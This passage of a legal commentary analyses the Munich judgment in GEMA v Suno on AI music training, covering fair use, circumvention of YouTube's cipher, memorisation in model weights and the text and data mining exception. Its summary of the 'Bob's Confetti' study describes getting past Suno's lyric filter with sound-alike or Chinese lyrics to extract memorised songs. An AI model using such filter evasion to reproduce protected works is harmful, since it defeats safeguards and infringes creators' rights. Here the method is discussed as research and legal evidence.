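In SKW Schwarz's summary of that remark, Judge Alsup said the outcome would have been different, but he wrote only that the authors could bring such a case if the outputs ever infringed. This leaves open whether they would win only over the outputs or over the training as well. The Munich court treated similar outputs as a reason to reject fair use for the training, which *Bartz* allows but does not require.

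### Purpose and character of the use

The court began its analysis of the first factor with *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 US Supreme Court decision. Andy Warhol had made a series of portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed one of them to a magazine. The Supreme Court considered only that licence. It found that the portrait and the photograph served essentially the same purpose of illustrating magazine articles about Prince.

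The Munich judges drew two rules from *Warhol*. First, a court must examine the specific use in dispute, because the same copying can be fair for one purpose but not another. Second, the court must consider how far the purpose of the use differs from that of the original, and weigh that difference against the commercial nature of the use. If the original and the copy serve much the same purpose and the use is commercial, the copier needs some other justification.

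Suno argued that it had copied the songs only to extract information about musical style, structure and relationships. It said that it wanted to build software, which has a completely different character from a song, and that it had installed safeguards against reproducing protected music. It also argued that any infringing outputs were too rare to change the basic purpose of the training.

The court accepted that training a music generator can be transformative, but found that Suno had gone beyond analysing the songs. Its model had memorised them, and the resulting recordings served the same purpose as the originals, because people could listen to, save and publish them. Suno's intentions did not matter, since *Warhol* requires courts to assess a use's purpose objectively. Suno also sold subscriptions, so the use was commercial.

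To show that the outputs were similar enough, the court compared the American and European tests. American courts first look for similarities in protected elements and then ask how an ordinary listener would hear the two pieces. European courts ask whether the creative elements of the original remain recognisable. The judges considered these tests equivalent and relied on their earlier findings under German law.

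Suno also argued that outputs which GEMA's own staff and lawyers had requested could not infringe GEMA's rights. The court replied that under US law GEMA was challenging only the copies made for training, and that the outputs were only evidence of those copies.

That reply makes the first factor harder to explain. Suno had never disputed the copying, so GEMA did not need the outputs to prove it. The court instead used them to determine the purpose of the training. But *Warhol* requires courts to examine the specific use that the claimant challenges, which here was copying millions of recordings to train a model. Six outputs from 338 attempts do not obviously show the purpose of that copying.

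A better argument for the court's conclusion would have been that Suno copied music to sell a product that makes music for people to listen to, so its purpose was close to that of the originals even when the output was a new song. Judge Chhabria suggested in a footnote in *Kadrey* that training is less transformative if the model is meant to produce works like those it learned from. The Munich court quoted part of that footnote, but used it to support its point about infringing outputs.

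### Stream-ripping and bad faith

The court then considered how Suno had obtained the recordings. 17 U.S.C. § 1201(a)(1)(A) forbids anyone to circumvent a technical measure that effectively controls access to a protected work. Suno had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher, but it argued that the cipher controls copying, not access, since anyone can play the videos for free. The distinction matters because, for copy controls, American law forbids only making or supplying tools to bypass them, not the bypassing itself.

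The Munich judges found that Suno had broken the US ban on circumventing access controls. They cited three American district court decisions that treated the rolling cipher as an access control. They reasoned that a measure can control both access and copying, and that it does not have to be impossible to defeat, because a ban on circumventing only unbreakable measures would have no purpose.

The court did not order anything on the basis of Section 1201 alone. It counted the circumvention heavily against Suno under the first fair use factor, though it thought Suno would have lost that factor anyway. American judges disagree about whether such conduct matters to fair use. Judge Alsup thought that piracy could hardly ever be fair use, while Judge Chhabria doubted that bad faith was important.

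LG München I wrote that the Supreme Court clearly counts unlawful acquisition against the user. The Munich court relied on *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which a magazine had quoted from a stolen manuscript. But in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court said it was justifiable to be sceptical that bad faith has any role in fair use. The Munich judges cited *Google v. Oracle* several times on other points but did not mention this passage. An expert on American law would probably have raised it.

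The court's findings on Suno's state of mind are also inconsistent. In paragraph 484, the court found that Suno had acted in bad faith. In paragraph 510, it left open whether Suno had made an honest mistake about the law, and in paragraph 544, it held that Suno had knowingly violated Section 1201.

### The nature of the songs and the amount copied

The second factor favours owners of creative works more than owners of factual ones. Suno pointed out that the songs had already been published. The court answered that copying an unpublished work is almost never fair, but that publication does little to help the user. The outputs also showed that Suno had taken the creative elements of the songs and not just ideas or facts. Judge Chhabria had decided this factor against Meta for the similar reason that a language model learns from an author's expression.

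On the third factor, Suno had copied the songs in full and said the training required it. American courts have allowed people to copy whole works when the purpose required it and the public never saw the copies. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), for instance, Accolade copied entire video games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console.

The court saw two differences. The public could hear substantial parts of the songs in Suno's outputs, and Suno had explained why it needed complete recordings in general but not why it needed these six.

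The first difference is convincing, and it also distinguishes the case from *Authors Guild v. Google*, on which Suno relied. Google had scanned entire books for its search engine but showed users at most three short excerpts per search and permanently blocked parts of every book.

The second difference makes the requirement too strict. A developer could never meet it for any particular work, because no single song is necessary in a collection of millions. Judge Chhabria instead asked whether Meta reasonably needed to copy whole books to train its model, and he decided that it did.

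### Market harm and the burden of proof

The fourth factor concerns the effect on the market for the original. Courts also ask what would happen if many people did the same thing as the defendant. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria described three ways in which AI training might cause harm:

- The model may reproduce the works or produce close substitutes.
- Unlicensed training may damage a market for training licences.
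- The model may produce works that do not infringe but compete with the originals.

GEMA defined the market as popular music that people listen to through streaming, downloads, radio and television. It expressly did not rely on a market for training licences, so the court disregarded Suno's extensive arguments about that market. The judges decided the market-effect factor on direct substitution, the first of the three kinds of market harm Judge Chhabria had described.

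Suno argued that GEMA had to prove that people listened to the outputs instead of the originals. If GEMA did not bear the full burden, Suno wanted the court to apply a German rule that a party must disclose relevant facts only it knows, which would have required GEMA to disclose its licence fees or revenue for each song. The court refused because American law governed the burden of proof. Fair use is a defence, so the defendant must prove its conditions, including the absence of significant market harm.

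Suno offered little evidence, mainly arguing that the outputs were not similar to the original songs and that GEMA had needed many attempts to get them. GEMA pointed to YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with Suno, and to a post by one of Suno's investors, who wrote that she now did most of her music listening on Suno. The court noted that the generator had about 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024. It considered the effect on the market substantial even if only one attempt in 176 produced a similar song.

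That calculation applies the rate of one in 176 without accounting for how many users paste in the original lyrics, a figure the court did not have. Suno said it had installed filters to block protected lyrics, but GEMA replied that they were not in place when it sued. This evidence does not prove lost sales, so the finding against Suno depends heavily on the burden of proof, which the court correctly placed on Suno under American law.

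In *Kadrey* the burden was the same, but Meta submitted evidence that its model had not harmed sales, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut it. In a later case, a better-prepared defendant with sales figures could change the result on this factor, but would still have to deal with recordings that sound like the originals.

All four fair use factors weighed against Suno, so the court's overall assessment was short. The court acknowledged that new technology can require a more generous view of fair use, but saw no need for one here. It observed that not every model memorises its training data and that developers can take licences.

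### An American injunction from German judges

German courts normally grant an injunction once they have found an infringement and a risk of repetition, but American law gives judges more discretion. Under section 502(a) of the Copyright Act, a court "may" grant an injunction, and in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court ruled out automatic injunctions. The claimant must show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would not be adequate compensation, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that the injunction would not harm the public interest.

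Suno argued that a German court lacked the factual basis to apply this standard. The judges answered that fairness is a familiar concept in German law. Since 2021, for example, the Patent Act has excluded injunctions that would cause disproportionate hardship.

The court then found that all four conditions for an injunction were met. Nobody could undo the unlicensed use, and GEMA could not know how many similar songs Suno had produced for other users. Damages would cover the past but not future outputs. Suno could avoid the injunction by taking a licence, which GEMA was willing to grant, and the public would still have other music generators.

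Suno had finished training versions 3.5 and 4, so the judges also considered whether there was anything left to prohibit. Under American law, a defendant who stops voluntarily must show clearly that the conduct is unlikely to resume, and Suno had not tried to do so.

An American judge might well have refused the injunction. Most of the harm that the Munich court described comes from the outputs, while this part of the order prohibits copying for training. GEMA's business is selling licences, which also suggests that money could compensate it. The US Supreme Court held in *eBay* that a willingness to license does not automatically rule out an injunction, so the Munich court was free to grant one, but it gave GEMA's willingness little weight.

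### Damages and the gap left by discovery

The court declared Suno liable for damages under 17 U.S.C. § 504 for the four songs to which GEMA held exclusive rights. American law does not require fault for this liability. A copyright owner can usually claim either its actual losses and the infringer's profits or statutory damages, a sum within a range set by the statute. GEMA had not claimed statutory damages, and the court did not have to set an amount.

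To calculate its losses or Suno's profits, GEMA needed to know how Suno had used the songs and what Suno had earned. In an American case, GEMA would have obtained this information through discovery, in which the parties must hand over relevant documents before trial. But discovery is procedural, and a German court follows German procedure, which has no equivalent. German law gives copyright owners a right to information, but that right is part of German substantive law, which did not govern the American claim.

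Either country's law, applied to the whole case, would have entitled GEMA to the information. But the court combined American substantive law with German procedure, so neither country's rule applied. Lawyers call this a *Normenmangel*, a lack of rules that arises only because a case falls between two legal systems. The court filled the gap by applying Section 242 of the German Civil Code, the general duty of good faith, by analogy. It ordered Suno to disclose the extent of its copying and its revenue.

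Suno objected that German courts make such adjustments only where a foreign court would have investigated the facts itself. The judges cited other German decisions, several of them in family cases, to show that the method applies more broadly. Their solution is sensible and narrower than American discovery, since it gives GEMA only the information it needs to calculate damages.

### Would an American court agree?

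Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* on 5 November 2026 that American law on AI training was still unsettled. A major ruling may come from New York, where a federal court is hearing the combined lawsuits of authors and newspapers against OpenAI. In September, the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide on fair use without a trial. On 6 November, he accepted 56 briefs from outside organisations and experts, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

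The Munich judgment does not mention *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, which supports GEMA's result for different reasons. Ross had used editorial summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The tool did not show users those summaries, but the trial judge rejected fair use, largely because Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw. By early October 2026, a federal appeals court had also ruled against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the appeals judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, though lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases very soon.

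The record companies' cases against Suno are the closest comparison. Universal, Sony and Warner sued in Massachusetts in June 2024. Warner has since settled (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case*, 2025). Universal and Sony filed a second suit on 18 September 2026 over another 60,202 recordings (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). They also allege that Suno indirectly trained its newer v6 models on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026).

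Suno takes much the same position on the facts as it did in Munich. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), a summary of the company's court filing, Suno admits that it trained on millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube with the download program YT-DLP. It again relies on fair use.

In August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor, who is hearing the first of these cases, refused to dismiss the record companies' Section 1201 claim over the rolling cipher. Two days later he allowed the same claim by a group of independent musicians to proceed, as Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno* describes. The musicians' claims over similar outputs also survived, according to MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026). At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, so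 these rulings show that the Munich court's view of the cipher is arguable in Massachusetts but do not confirm it.

He has not yet ruled on fair use. A March 2026 scheduling order moved that stage of the first case to 8 January 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026). On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second case until then, PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reported.

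Even that ruling may not answer GEMA's question. GEMA enforces rights in compositions, while the record companies own rights in particular recordings. Under Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the right in a recording does not cover a new recording that merely imitates it. If Suno generates a new recording of the melody of "Forever Young", it may infringe the rights in the composition but not the record company's rights. The record companies may therefore find it harder to use similar outputs against Suno, and a win for Suno over them would not necessarily contradict the Munich judgment.

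On GEMA's evidence, an American court would probably also reject fair use for these songs, though this is uncertain. Suno used creative works to build a commercial product for the same listeners, some of its recordings closely resembled the originals, and it offered little evidence on market harm. *Ross* and the reasoning in *Kadrey* both support rejecting fair use. *Bartz* is the main obstacle, because an American judge could follow it by treating the training as fair use and the similar outputs as a separate infringement. An American court would be less likely to agree with the Munich court on the injunction, and Suno could challenge GEMA's standing for the two songs by three co-authors.

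## The model stored on servers in Germany

GEMA's first claim under German law was about the finished model, while the American claim was about audio files. GEMA argued that Suno had copied the six songs in Germany simply by keeping the model there. LG München I agreed. It found as a fact that the model contained the songs, and held that parameters can legally be a copy and that no exception permitted this one.

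### Why the location of the servers mattered

The German reproduction right did not apply to anything Suno had done in the United States, and GEMA had argued only under German law that the model was a copy. GEMA's claim over the model therefore depended entirely on the edge servers in Germany.

Suno kept the model on these servers, along with each new recording while the software was generating it. Suno said that the recordings disappeared from the edge servers after a few minutes and that it stored the finished versions in the United States. That might have helped Suno over the recordings, but it did not rebut the claim about the model.

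An outside provider ran the edge servers, which raises the question of who made the German copy. GEMA argued that Suno had accepted that the model would end up in Germany, even if it had not chosen the region. The court gave no separate reasons on this point. It stated in paragraph 239 that Suno stores the models on edge servers in Germany.

The injunction forbids Suno to copy the songs itself or to have others copy them. Suno objected to this wording, arguing that GEMA had shown no risk that third parties would repeat the infringement. LG München I replied that GEMA did not have to show this, because liability as an infringer already includes the lesser liability of an intermediary.

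Holding Suno responsible makes sense, since it used the servers to run its own product. The court could easily have explained this but did not. When discussing the outputs, it cited a Federal Court of Justice rule that the maker of a copy is whoever technically brings it about, and it examined who controlled the process. It did not apply that rule to the stored model, so Suno could argue on appeal that the provider made this copy.

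On 7 April 2026, four weeks after the hearing, Suno told the court that it no longer kept any model weights on German servers. The judges disregarded this new fact because it came too late. They added that it would not have prevented an injunction anyway, because Suno had made no binding promise, backed by a penalty, to stop infringing. Under German law, one infringement creates a presumption that the infringer will do it again, and only such a promise removes that presumption.

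### How the court found the songs in the model

Suno rejected GEMA's definition of memorisation. It argued that parts of a model can learn to recognise a training example and give the matching response without storing the example. It called outputs that merely resemble a training work "memorisation effects" and argued that they prove nothing about the parameters. GEMA replied that researchers do not use that term.

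The court held that a model has memorised a work if its parameters contain at least part of the work's content, and not just patterns and correlations. The copy does not have to be complete or exact. An exact copy of a recording is hard to imagine because encoding discards detail, but most of that detail is hard for people to perceive. The judges pointed to research on image generators in which an output counts as memorised if its pixels differ very little from the original's.

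They then described two ways to prove memorisation. If the training data are known, researchers can compare them with the outputs, provided that the prompts leave the result open and the outputs are complex enough. Otherwise, they can measure how certain the model is when it produces a passage, because certainty tends to be high for memorised material. People who use Suno's website cannot see these internal values, but GEMA did not need them because Suno admitted training on the six songs.

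Suno accused GEMA of provoking the result with thousands of complex prompts. GEMA had in fact entered 3,779 prompts, but only 338 of them concerned these songs. Besides the lyrics and the title, they specified only a style:

| Song | Style entered | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 |
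| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of…)" | Latino Pop | 4 |

At two recordings per prompt, GEMA would have received about 676 recordings, of which it submitted six.

The judges compared these six with the originals by ear and in musical notation. In the verse of "Big in Japan", the output matched every note of the original melody. The verse of "Forever Young" differed by a single passing note. Some of the other matches were looser. The chorus of "Rasputin" was in a different key from the original and followed the melody like a lower second voice. In "Daddy Cool", the bass line was simpler, some notes and chords differed, and the string parts only resembled the originals.

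The court ruled out coincidence for all six because the music was long and complex and matched the originals so extensively. Suno had not claimed coincidence. For "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation. The evidence for "Daddy Cool" is weaker, because a model could have picked up some of the shared features from disco music in general.

The same court had already used this method in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics decided in November 2025. According to PwC's *LG München*, a summary of that judgment, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs, ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, and concluded that the model's parameters contained them. The Suno judgment repeats some of the earlier judgment's wording. Paragraph 258 rules out coincidence as the reason the model reproduced the *lyrics*,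 although the Suno case was only about music.

Text is easier to compare than music because one can check whether two passages contain the same words. With music, the judges had to decide how much a song can change and still be recognisable to a listener. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI judgment is under appeal, and Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) says the appeal is before the Munich Court of Appeals. If that court rejects this way of proving memorisation, the finding against Suno will also be harder to defend.

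### What researchers found when they tested Suno

The court relied on *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025), a study that had tested Suno's generator, as evidence that music models can memorise songs. The researchers tested whether lyrics that only sound like the originals would lead a model to reproduce the original music. They used such lyrics because Suno's filter blocked the original English ones. In Eminem's "Lose Yourself", for example, "mom's spaghetti" became "Bob's confetti".

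A language model wrote the new lyrics, keeping the rhymes, stresses and number of syllables. The researchers scored how closely the new words sounded like the old ones and kept only the high-scoring versions. They then had Suno generate about 30 recordings, covering 11 rap, pop and K-pop songs, none of which was among GEMA's six. An AI system that compares audio rated each recording's similarity to the original from 0 to 1.

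For comparison, the researchers also tried random words and paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the sound. These are the average scores in an early 2026 revision of the study (the court used the 2025 version):

| Lyrics entered | Melody | Rhythm | Harmony | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Paraphrases | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Sound-alike lyrics | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

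The difference between random and sound-alike lyrics is large, but the average of 0.91 makes the effect look more uniform than it was. Melody scores for individual songs ranged from 0.43 for Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso" to 0.93 for PSY's "Gentleman". The scores for melody, rhythm and harmony average only about 0.76 over all 11 songs. The comparison groups were also small, with six recordings for random words and eight for paraphrases.

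GEMA had entered the original lyrics, not sound-alikes. Roh and colleagues could do the same on Suno only with Chinese lyrics, which the filter did not block. They reported melody scores of 0.99 and 0.90 for two Cantonese songs. This is the closest parallel to GEMA's test, but it covers only two songs.

The researchers also asked 15 people to rate how similar generated songs were to the originals. Their ratings support the study's general method but provide little evidence about Suno, because the generated songs came from another model, YuE.

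The judges concluded from the study that Suno's model is particularly prone to reproducing the music that goes with a given set of lyrics. The study supports this conclusion for some well-known songs, but it cannot show what the model retained of "Rasputin" or "Daddy Cool". The finding about GEMA's songs therefore depends on GEMA's own recordings.

### Storage space, selection and the influence of lyrics

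Suno argued that its parameters were too small to hold even 1 per cent of the training data. It also asked why the model would have stored these six songs in particular. The court considered both points irrelevant, because GEMA had never claimed that the model contained all the training data and did not have to explain why the model had memorised these songs.

The figures don't help Suno much either, because it had trained on millions of recordings, and even 0.1 per cent of one million is a thousand songs.

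The model probably memorised these songs in particular because they are hits that exist in many versions. Researchers suspect that models mainly memorise works that occur several times in the training data. Suno itself explained that several versions of a work strengthen the link a model learns between the work's title or lyrics and its musical features. If a user then enters the same title or lyrics, the output tends to have similar features. The court quoted this explanation, which is close to what GEMA alleged.

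GEMA openly said that, for each song, it had chosen the recording that showed the infringement most clearly. The judges saw no problem in this, explaining that the core of the model always calculates the same probabilities from the same input and that chance enters only when the software selects from the possible continuations. A model can therefore contain a song without reproducing it every time.

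This explains why the outputs differed, but it does not show whether GEMA's selection was misleading. Anyone who keeps the best of hundreds of recordings will find some resemblance to almost any song. Selection hardly matters when a long melody matches note for note, because a few hundred attempts would not produce such a match by luck. It matters more for a looser match, although GEMA needed only 14 prompts for "Daddy Cool" and 8 for "Rasputin".

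The numbers also do not measure how often the generator reproduced a song. GEMA said that other recordings also infringed, but it did not submit them, so it does not follow that 175 of the 176 prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" failed.

Suno argued that the lyrics themselves had steered the music. It said that the number of syllables, the stresses and the punctuation dictate the rhythm and the shape of the melody, so anyone who enters the original lyrics will get something like the original song.

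The court accepted only a small part of this. Composers usually put stressed syllables on strong beats, but lyrics do not determine the pitches, intervals, chords, key or tempo. The same words can become a slow ballad or a fast dance song. The styles GEMA entered were also too general to lead to a particular tune.

Roh and colleagues' results support the court on this point. If lyrics influenced only rhythm, sound-alike lyrics should have produced music that matched the originals in rhythm but not in melody or harmony, yet similarity scores were high for all three. The lyrics do steer the output, but apparently because the model has learned which music goes with them.

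One could test Suno's theory by entering the lyrics of a song that was not in the training data and checking whether the output resembles the song's melody. A court-appointed expert could have run this test, but the judges refused Suno's request for an expert on whether the model had stored the songs. They said that whether parameters are a copy is a legal question, that Suno had not properly addressed the studies GEMA had filed, and that it had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs.

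The first reason is correct but does not cover the whole request, which includes the technical question of whether outputs can prove what is in a model. The other two reasons are stronger for the close matches than for "Daddy Cool". A higher court could agree with the Munich judges on the law and still want an expert opinion on the technical question.

### When parameters count as a copy

The reproduction right in Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive and Section 16 of the German Copyright Act covers indirect and temporary copies. German courts require that the work be fixed in a physical object from which people can perceive it, if necessary with a technical device. A vinyl record meets this test even though people need a record player to hear the music.

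The court identified the servers as the physical object because they store the model's parameters, which contain the songs. It did not matter that the parameters only express probabilities, because the reproduction right applies regardless of the technology used.

The judges compared the model with MP3 and progressive JPEG files. An MP3 leaves out much of the original sound and keeps mainly what people can hear, yet the Court of Justice of the European Union treats it as a copy. A progressive JPEG, an image file that loads in increasingly sharp stages, has its information scattered across the file. A copy can therefore be incomplete and spread over many numbers, none of which is a protected work by itself.

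Both comparisons are useful, but they leave out a difference that Suno stressed. An MP3 file plays the same recording every time, whereas Suno's generator gives different results for the same prompt. Suno argued that a copy must be stable, have a definite location in the system and allow someone to reproduce it repeatedly. The court replied that the parameters do not change and that anyone with full access to them could retrieve the songs repeatedly. It also found nothing in Article 2 that requires repeatable playback. Section 16(2) mentions repeatable playback, but parliament added that paragraph in 1965 to make clear that records and tapes were covered, not to narrow the right.

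Suno also relied on *Levola Hengelo*, a 2018 case about the taste of a spreadable cheese. The Court of Justice had held that copyright protects only what can be identified precisely and objectively, and a taste cannot be. Suno argued that copies must meet the same requirement. The Munich judges answered that the requirement determines whether something is a *work*, and that the Court of Justice had named music as an example that meets it.

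On the second condition, Suno said that nobody can listen to parameters because no "parameter player" exists. The court replied that an ordinary user can hear the songs by entering a simple prompt into Suno's own generator. The condition would have been met even if only specialists with full access to the model could do this.

The court's wording in paragraph 269 is broad. It considered it sufficient that training had enabled the model to generate sequences that recognisably reproduce the songs. But a model that had learned only general rules of music could also produce a simple existing tune without containing it. The court avoids this problem only because it had already found that the model had memorised these songs. Without that finding, the comparison with an MP3 file would not work, and an English court has held that model weights were not a copy.

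### Why the text and data mining exception did not apply

Suno argued that even if the model contained copies, the text and data mining exception in Section 44b of the Copyright Act permitted them. Under the Act, the purpose of such mining is to obtain information, especially about patterns, trends and correlations. Suno said it made no difference whether a copy arose during training or afterwards.

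To decide this, the court used *Kneschke v LAION*, a photographer's case in the Hamburg courts against the organisation behind a data set for AI training. Drawing on the first-instance judgment of September 2024, the Munich court distinguished three phases:

1. Collecting the works and converting them into a machine-readable format
2. Analysing them and training the model
3. Using the finished model with prompts

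The Munich court also cited the appeal judgment of December 2025 for the view that the text and data mining exception can apply to AI training. On that view, developers may copy works to prepare a training data set if they meet the other conditions. But the Munich court limited the exception to this first phase. The analysis in the second phase needs no exception if it extracts only information, because copyright does not protect information. If the model also retains the works themselves, the process is no longer just text and data mining.

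The wording of Section 44b supports this, because it permits only copies made *for* text and data mining, and the copies in the model were not used for further analysis. The court also reasoned that authors receive no payment under Section 44b because lawmakers assumed that copying for analysis would hardly affect their income, which does not hold for a model that can reproduce the songs. For the same reason, the judges refused to extend the exception by analogy. The developer creates the risk of memorisation, and the judges saw no reason why authors should bear it.

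The three phases do not quite fit the German copy, because Suno trained the model in the United States and then put the finished model on a server in Germany for customers to use. This makes the court's conclusion easier to defend, since storing a model for that purpose is not analysis.

In paragraph 304, the judges went further and wrote that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. This statement did not affect the result, and it is difficult to reconcile with their view that the exception covers preparing training data. A developer cannot know in advance which works a model will memorise, so under the reasoning in paragraph 304, copying that seemed lawful when the developer collected the data could turn out to be unlawful because of what happened in training.

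The second ground was that Suno lacked lawful access to the songs, which the exception also requires. Works freely available on the internet normally meet this condition, but the court distinguished between listening to the songs on YouTube and downloading them. Suno had obtained the files unlawfully by circumventing the rolling cipher. As in its analysis of US law, the court did not require the cipher to be unbreakable.

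This ground could affect more developers than the first, because it does not depend on memorisation. Text and data mining usually requires a copy of the work, so a platform that lets people watch or listen but uses technical measures to block downloads could rule out the exception for everything it hosts. The court did not discuss whether lawmakers intended that, or why the German condition should apply to downloads Suno made in the United States. Even if a higher court disagreed on either point, the first ground would still be enough to reject the exception.

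The court rejected the exception on both grounds, so it did not decide whether the right holders had also excluded it by validly reserving their rights. GEMA had published a reservation in the legal notice on its website. It also relied on YouTube's terms of use and robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a site automated programs may visit. Suno replied that GEMA's notice was not machine-readable and was in the wrong place, that YouTube had no power to reserve the composers' rights, and that until at least June 2025 the robots.txt file had not contained the command GEMA relied on. These arguments could matter more than the rolling cipher for developers who take music from public websites without circumventing any protection.

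## The service and its songs reaching users in Germany

One of GEMA's remaining two claims was about Suno offering its generator to people in Germany. The other was about people there being able to hear the six recordings that the generator had produced for GEMA's staff and lawyers. Suno runs its website from the United States, but LG München I upheld both claims under German law, on a different legal ground from the one GEMA had put first.

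### When a foreign website infringes copyright in Germany

German copyright covers only acts in Germany, but people there can open almost any website in the world. If access alone were enough for an infringement, every site operator would have to comply with every country's copyright law. Courts therefore require a link between the website and the country. The required strength of that link depends on whether they are deciding on jurisdiction or infringement.

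In *An Evening with Marlene Dietrich* (2016), the Federal Court of Justice held that German courts can hear a claim of online copyright infringement if the site is accessible in Germany, even if its operator did not target users there. The EU's rules on where damage occurs are similarly broad. GEMA's allegation that Suno offered its generator in Munich was therefore enough to establish jurisdiction.

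The infringement itself needs a closer link. The leading EU decision, *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012), concerned live data from English and Scottish football matches. Sportradar sent this data from servers in Germany and Austria to the customers of betting companies in Britain, and Football Dataco said the data came from its own database. Sportradar argued that anything it did took place where its servers were.

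The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It held that sending data to a user's computer in another country is also an act in that country if there is evidence that the sender meant to target the public there. It is not enough that people there can access the data. The court listed as possible evidence that the data concerned British matches, that Sportradar had contracts with companies serving British customers, and that the service was in English. It also warned that if only the server's location counted, operators could escape European law by putting their servers outside the EU. The case was about the special EU right in databases, but the same problem arises in copyright.

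The Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar approach to trade marks in *Hotel Maritime* (2004). A hotel in Copenhagen advertised on a German-language website under a name close to that of a German hotel chain. The court required a commercially relevant link with Germany and found the link too weak because the hotel provided its rooms in Denmark.

LG München I used neither test when it examined communication to the public. Instead, it reasoned in paragraph 375 that Suno interfered with the German right because the edge servers held the model in Germany. In the next paragraph, the court said that the mere possibility of access is enough, but that only answers whether Suno communicated the songs at all, not where it did so.

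By relying on the location of the servers, the court left its ruling more open to challenge than it needed to be. If Suno has removed its model weights from Germany, as it told the court after the hearing, it could use the court's wording to argue that any later communication takes place only in America. Under *Football Dataco*, moving the servers would make no difference as long as Suno still targeted German users.

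The judgment contains a little evidence that Suno targets Germany. People in Germany can register, and the edge servers made the service faster for them, though the outside provider has such servers worldwide. Suno's prices are in dollars, which is evidence against targeting. The judgment does not include Suno's user numbers or revenue in Germany. A court that applied the test would probably find that Suno targets Germany, but it would want those figures.

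### Why the making-available claim failed

Section 19a of the Copyright Act gives authors the right to make a work available so that members of the public can access it from a place and at a time of their choice. A streaming service is the typical example, because a listener can choose to play "Rasputin" at midnight.

Suno's generator is less dependable. The court reasoned that a user who may need up to 176 identical prompts to get a song does not get it at a time of their choosing. GEMA had to prove that every prompt gave access to the songs. It did not file its other recordings of the six songs, even after Suno had disputed in detail that they infringed. It filed further recordings only of songs that were not part of the case.

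The dismissal covers all six songs, although the free account's daily limit would cause a much longer delay for some than for others. At ten songs a day, and if each recording counts as a song, running the prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" would take about five weeks, while running those for "Mambo No. 5" would take no more than a day. The court could have considered each song separately. GEMA might also have done better if it had filed all its recordings of "Mambo No. 5", since there were only about eight.

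SKW Schwarz describes Section 19a as GEMA's alternative argument, but it was the primary one.

### Why the broader right applied

The unnamed right in Section 15(2) follows Article 3(1) of the InfoSoc Directive, which requires an act of communication and a public.

LG München I found an act of communication because Suno had opened access to the memorised songs through its user interface. The act was complete as soon as Suno switched on online access, whether or not anyone retrieved the songs.

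In EU law, a public means an indefinite and fairly large number of possible recipients. Suno's service met this condition because anyone with an internet connection can register for free. The work must also reach people the right holder did not have in mind when authorising an earlier communication, unless the new communication uses a different technical process. Composers who allow their music on one website have not agreed to its use on another, and the court considered this even clearer for an AI model.

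Suno objected that a recording stays private unless the user releases it, and that the same prompt does not reliably produce the same result. The court answered that the number of prompts shows only that one prompt does not always lead to an identical infringement. It considered the generator popular enough for even a low success rate to matter, as it did in its analysis of market harm under American law.

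King (2026), a report on the ruling in the trade publication JUVE Patent, states that simply making the model and the application available infringed "the right of public performance". This could mislead readers, because the court dismissed the claim for making available, and the case involved no performance in front of an audience. "Communication to the public" is the more accurate term.

### Are the two findings consistent?

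The court's findings look contradictory, because it held that users cannot get the songs when they want them, and then that Suno keeps the songs ready for them to retrieve.

The two rights protect against different things, which resolves part of the contradiction. Section 19a concerns how much choice an individual user has, while the broader right also covers communications whose timing the recipient cannot choose. For example, a radio station that plays "Daddy Cool" communicates the song to the public even though listeners cannot decide when it plays.

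This comparison fits the six recordings better than it fits the offer of the generator, because Suno sent the recordings to a user, as a radio station does, while the offer only made access possible. To show that possible access is enough, the court relied on the right of making works available online in Article 8 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty, which the InfoSoc Directive implements. But that right contains the same condition about place and time that GEMA had just failed to meet, so the court was taking a rule from a right it had already decided did not apply.

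A different weakness in the claim about the recordings is that each one went only to the people working for GEMA, and others can open an unpublished recording only with its direct address. The court therefore counted everyone who could obtain the *song*, rather than that recording. EU case law supports this, because the relevant number is how many people can access the same work, at once or one after another.

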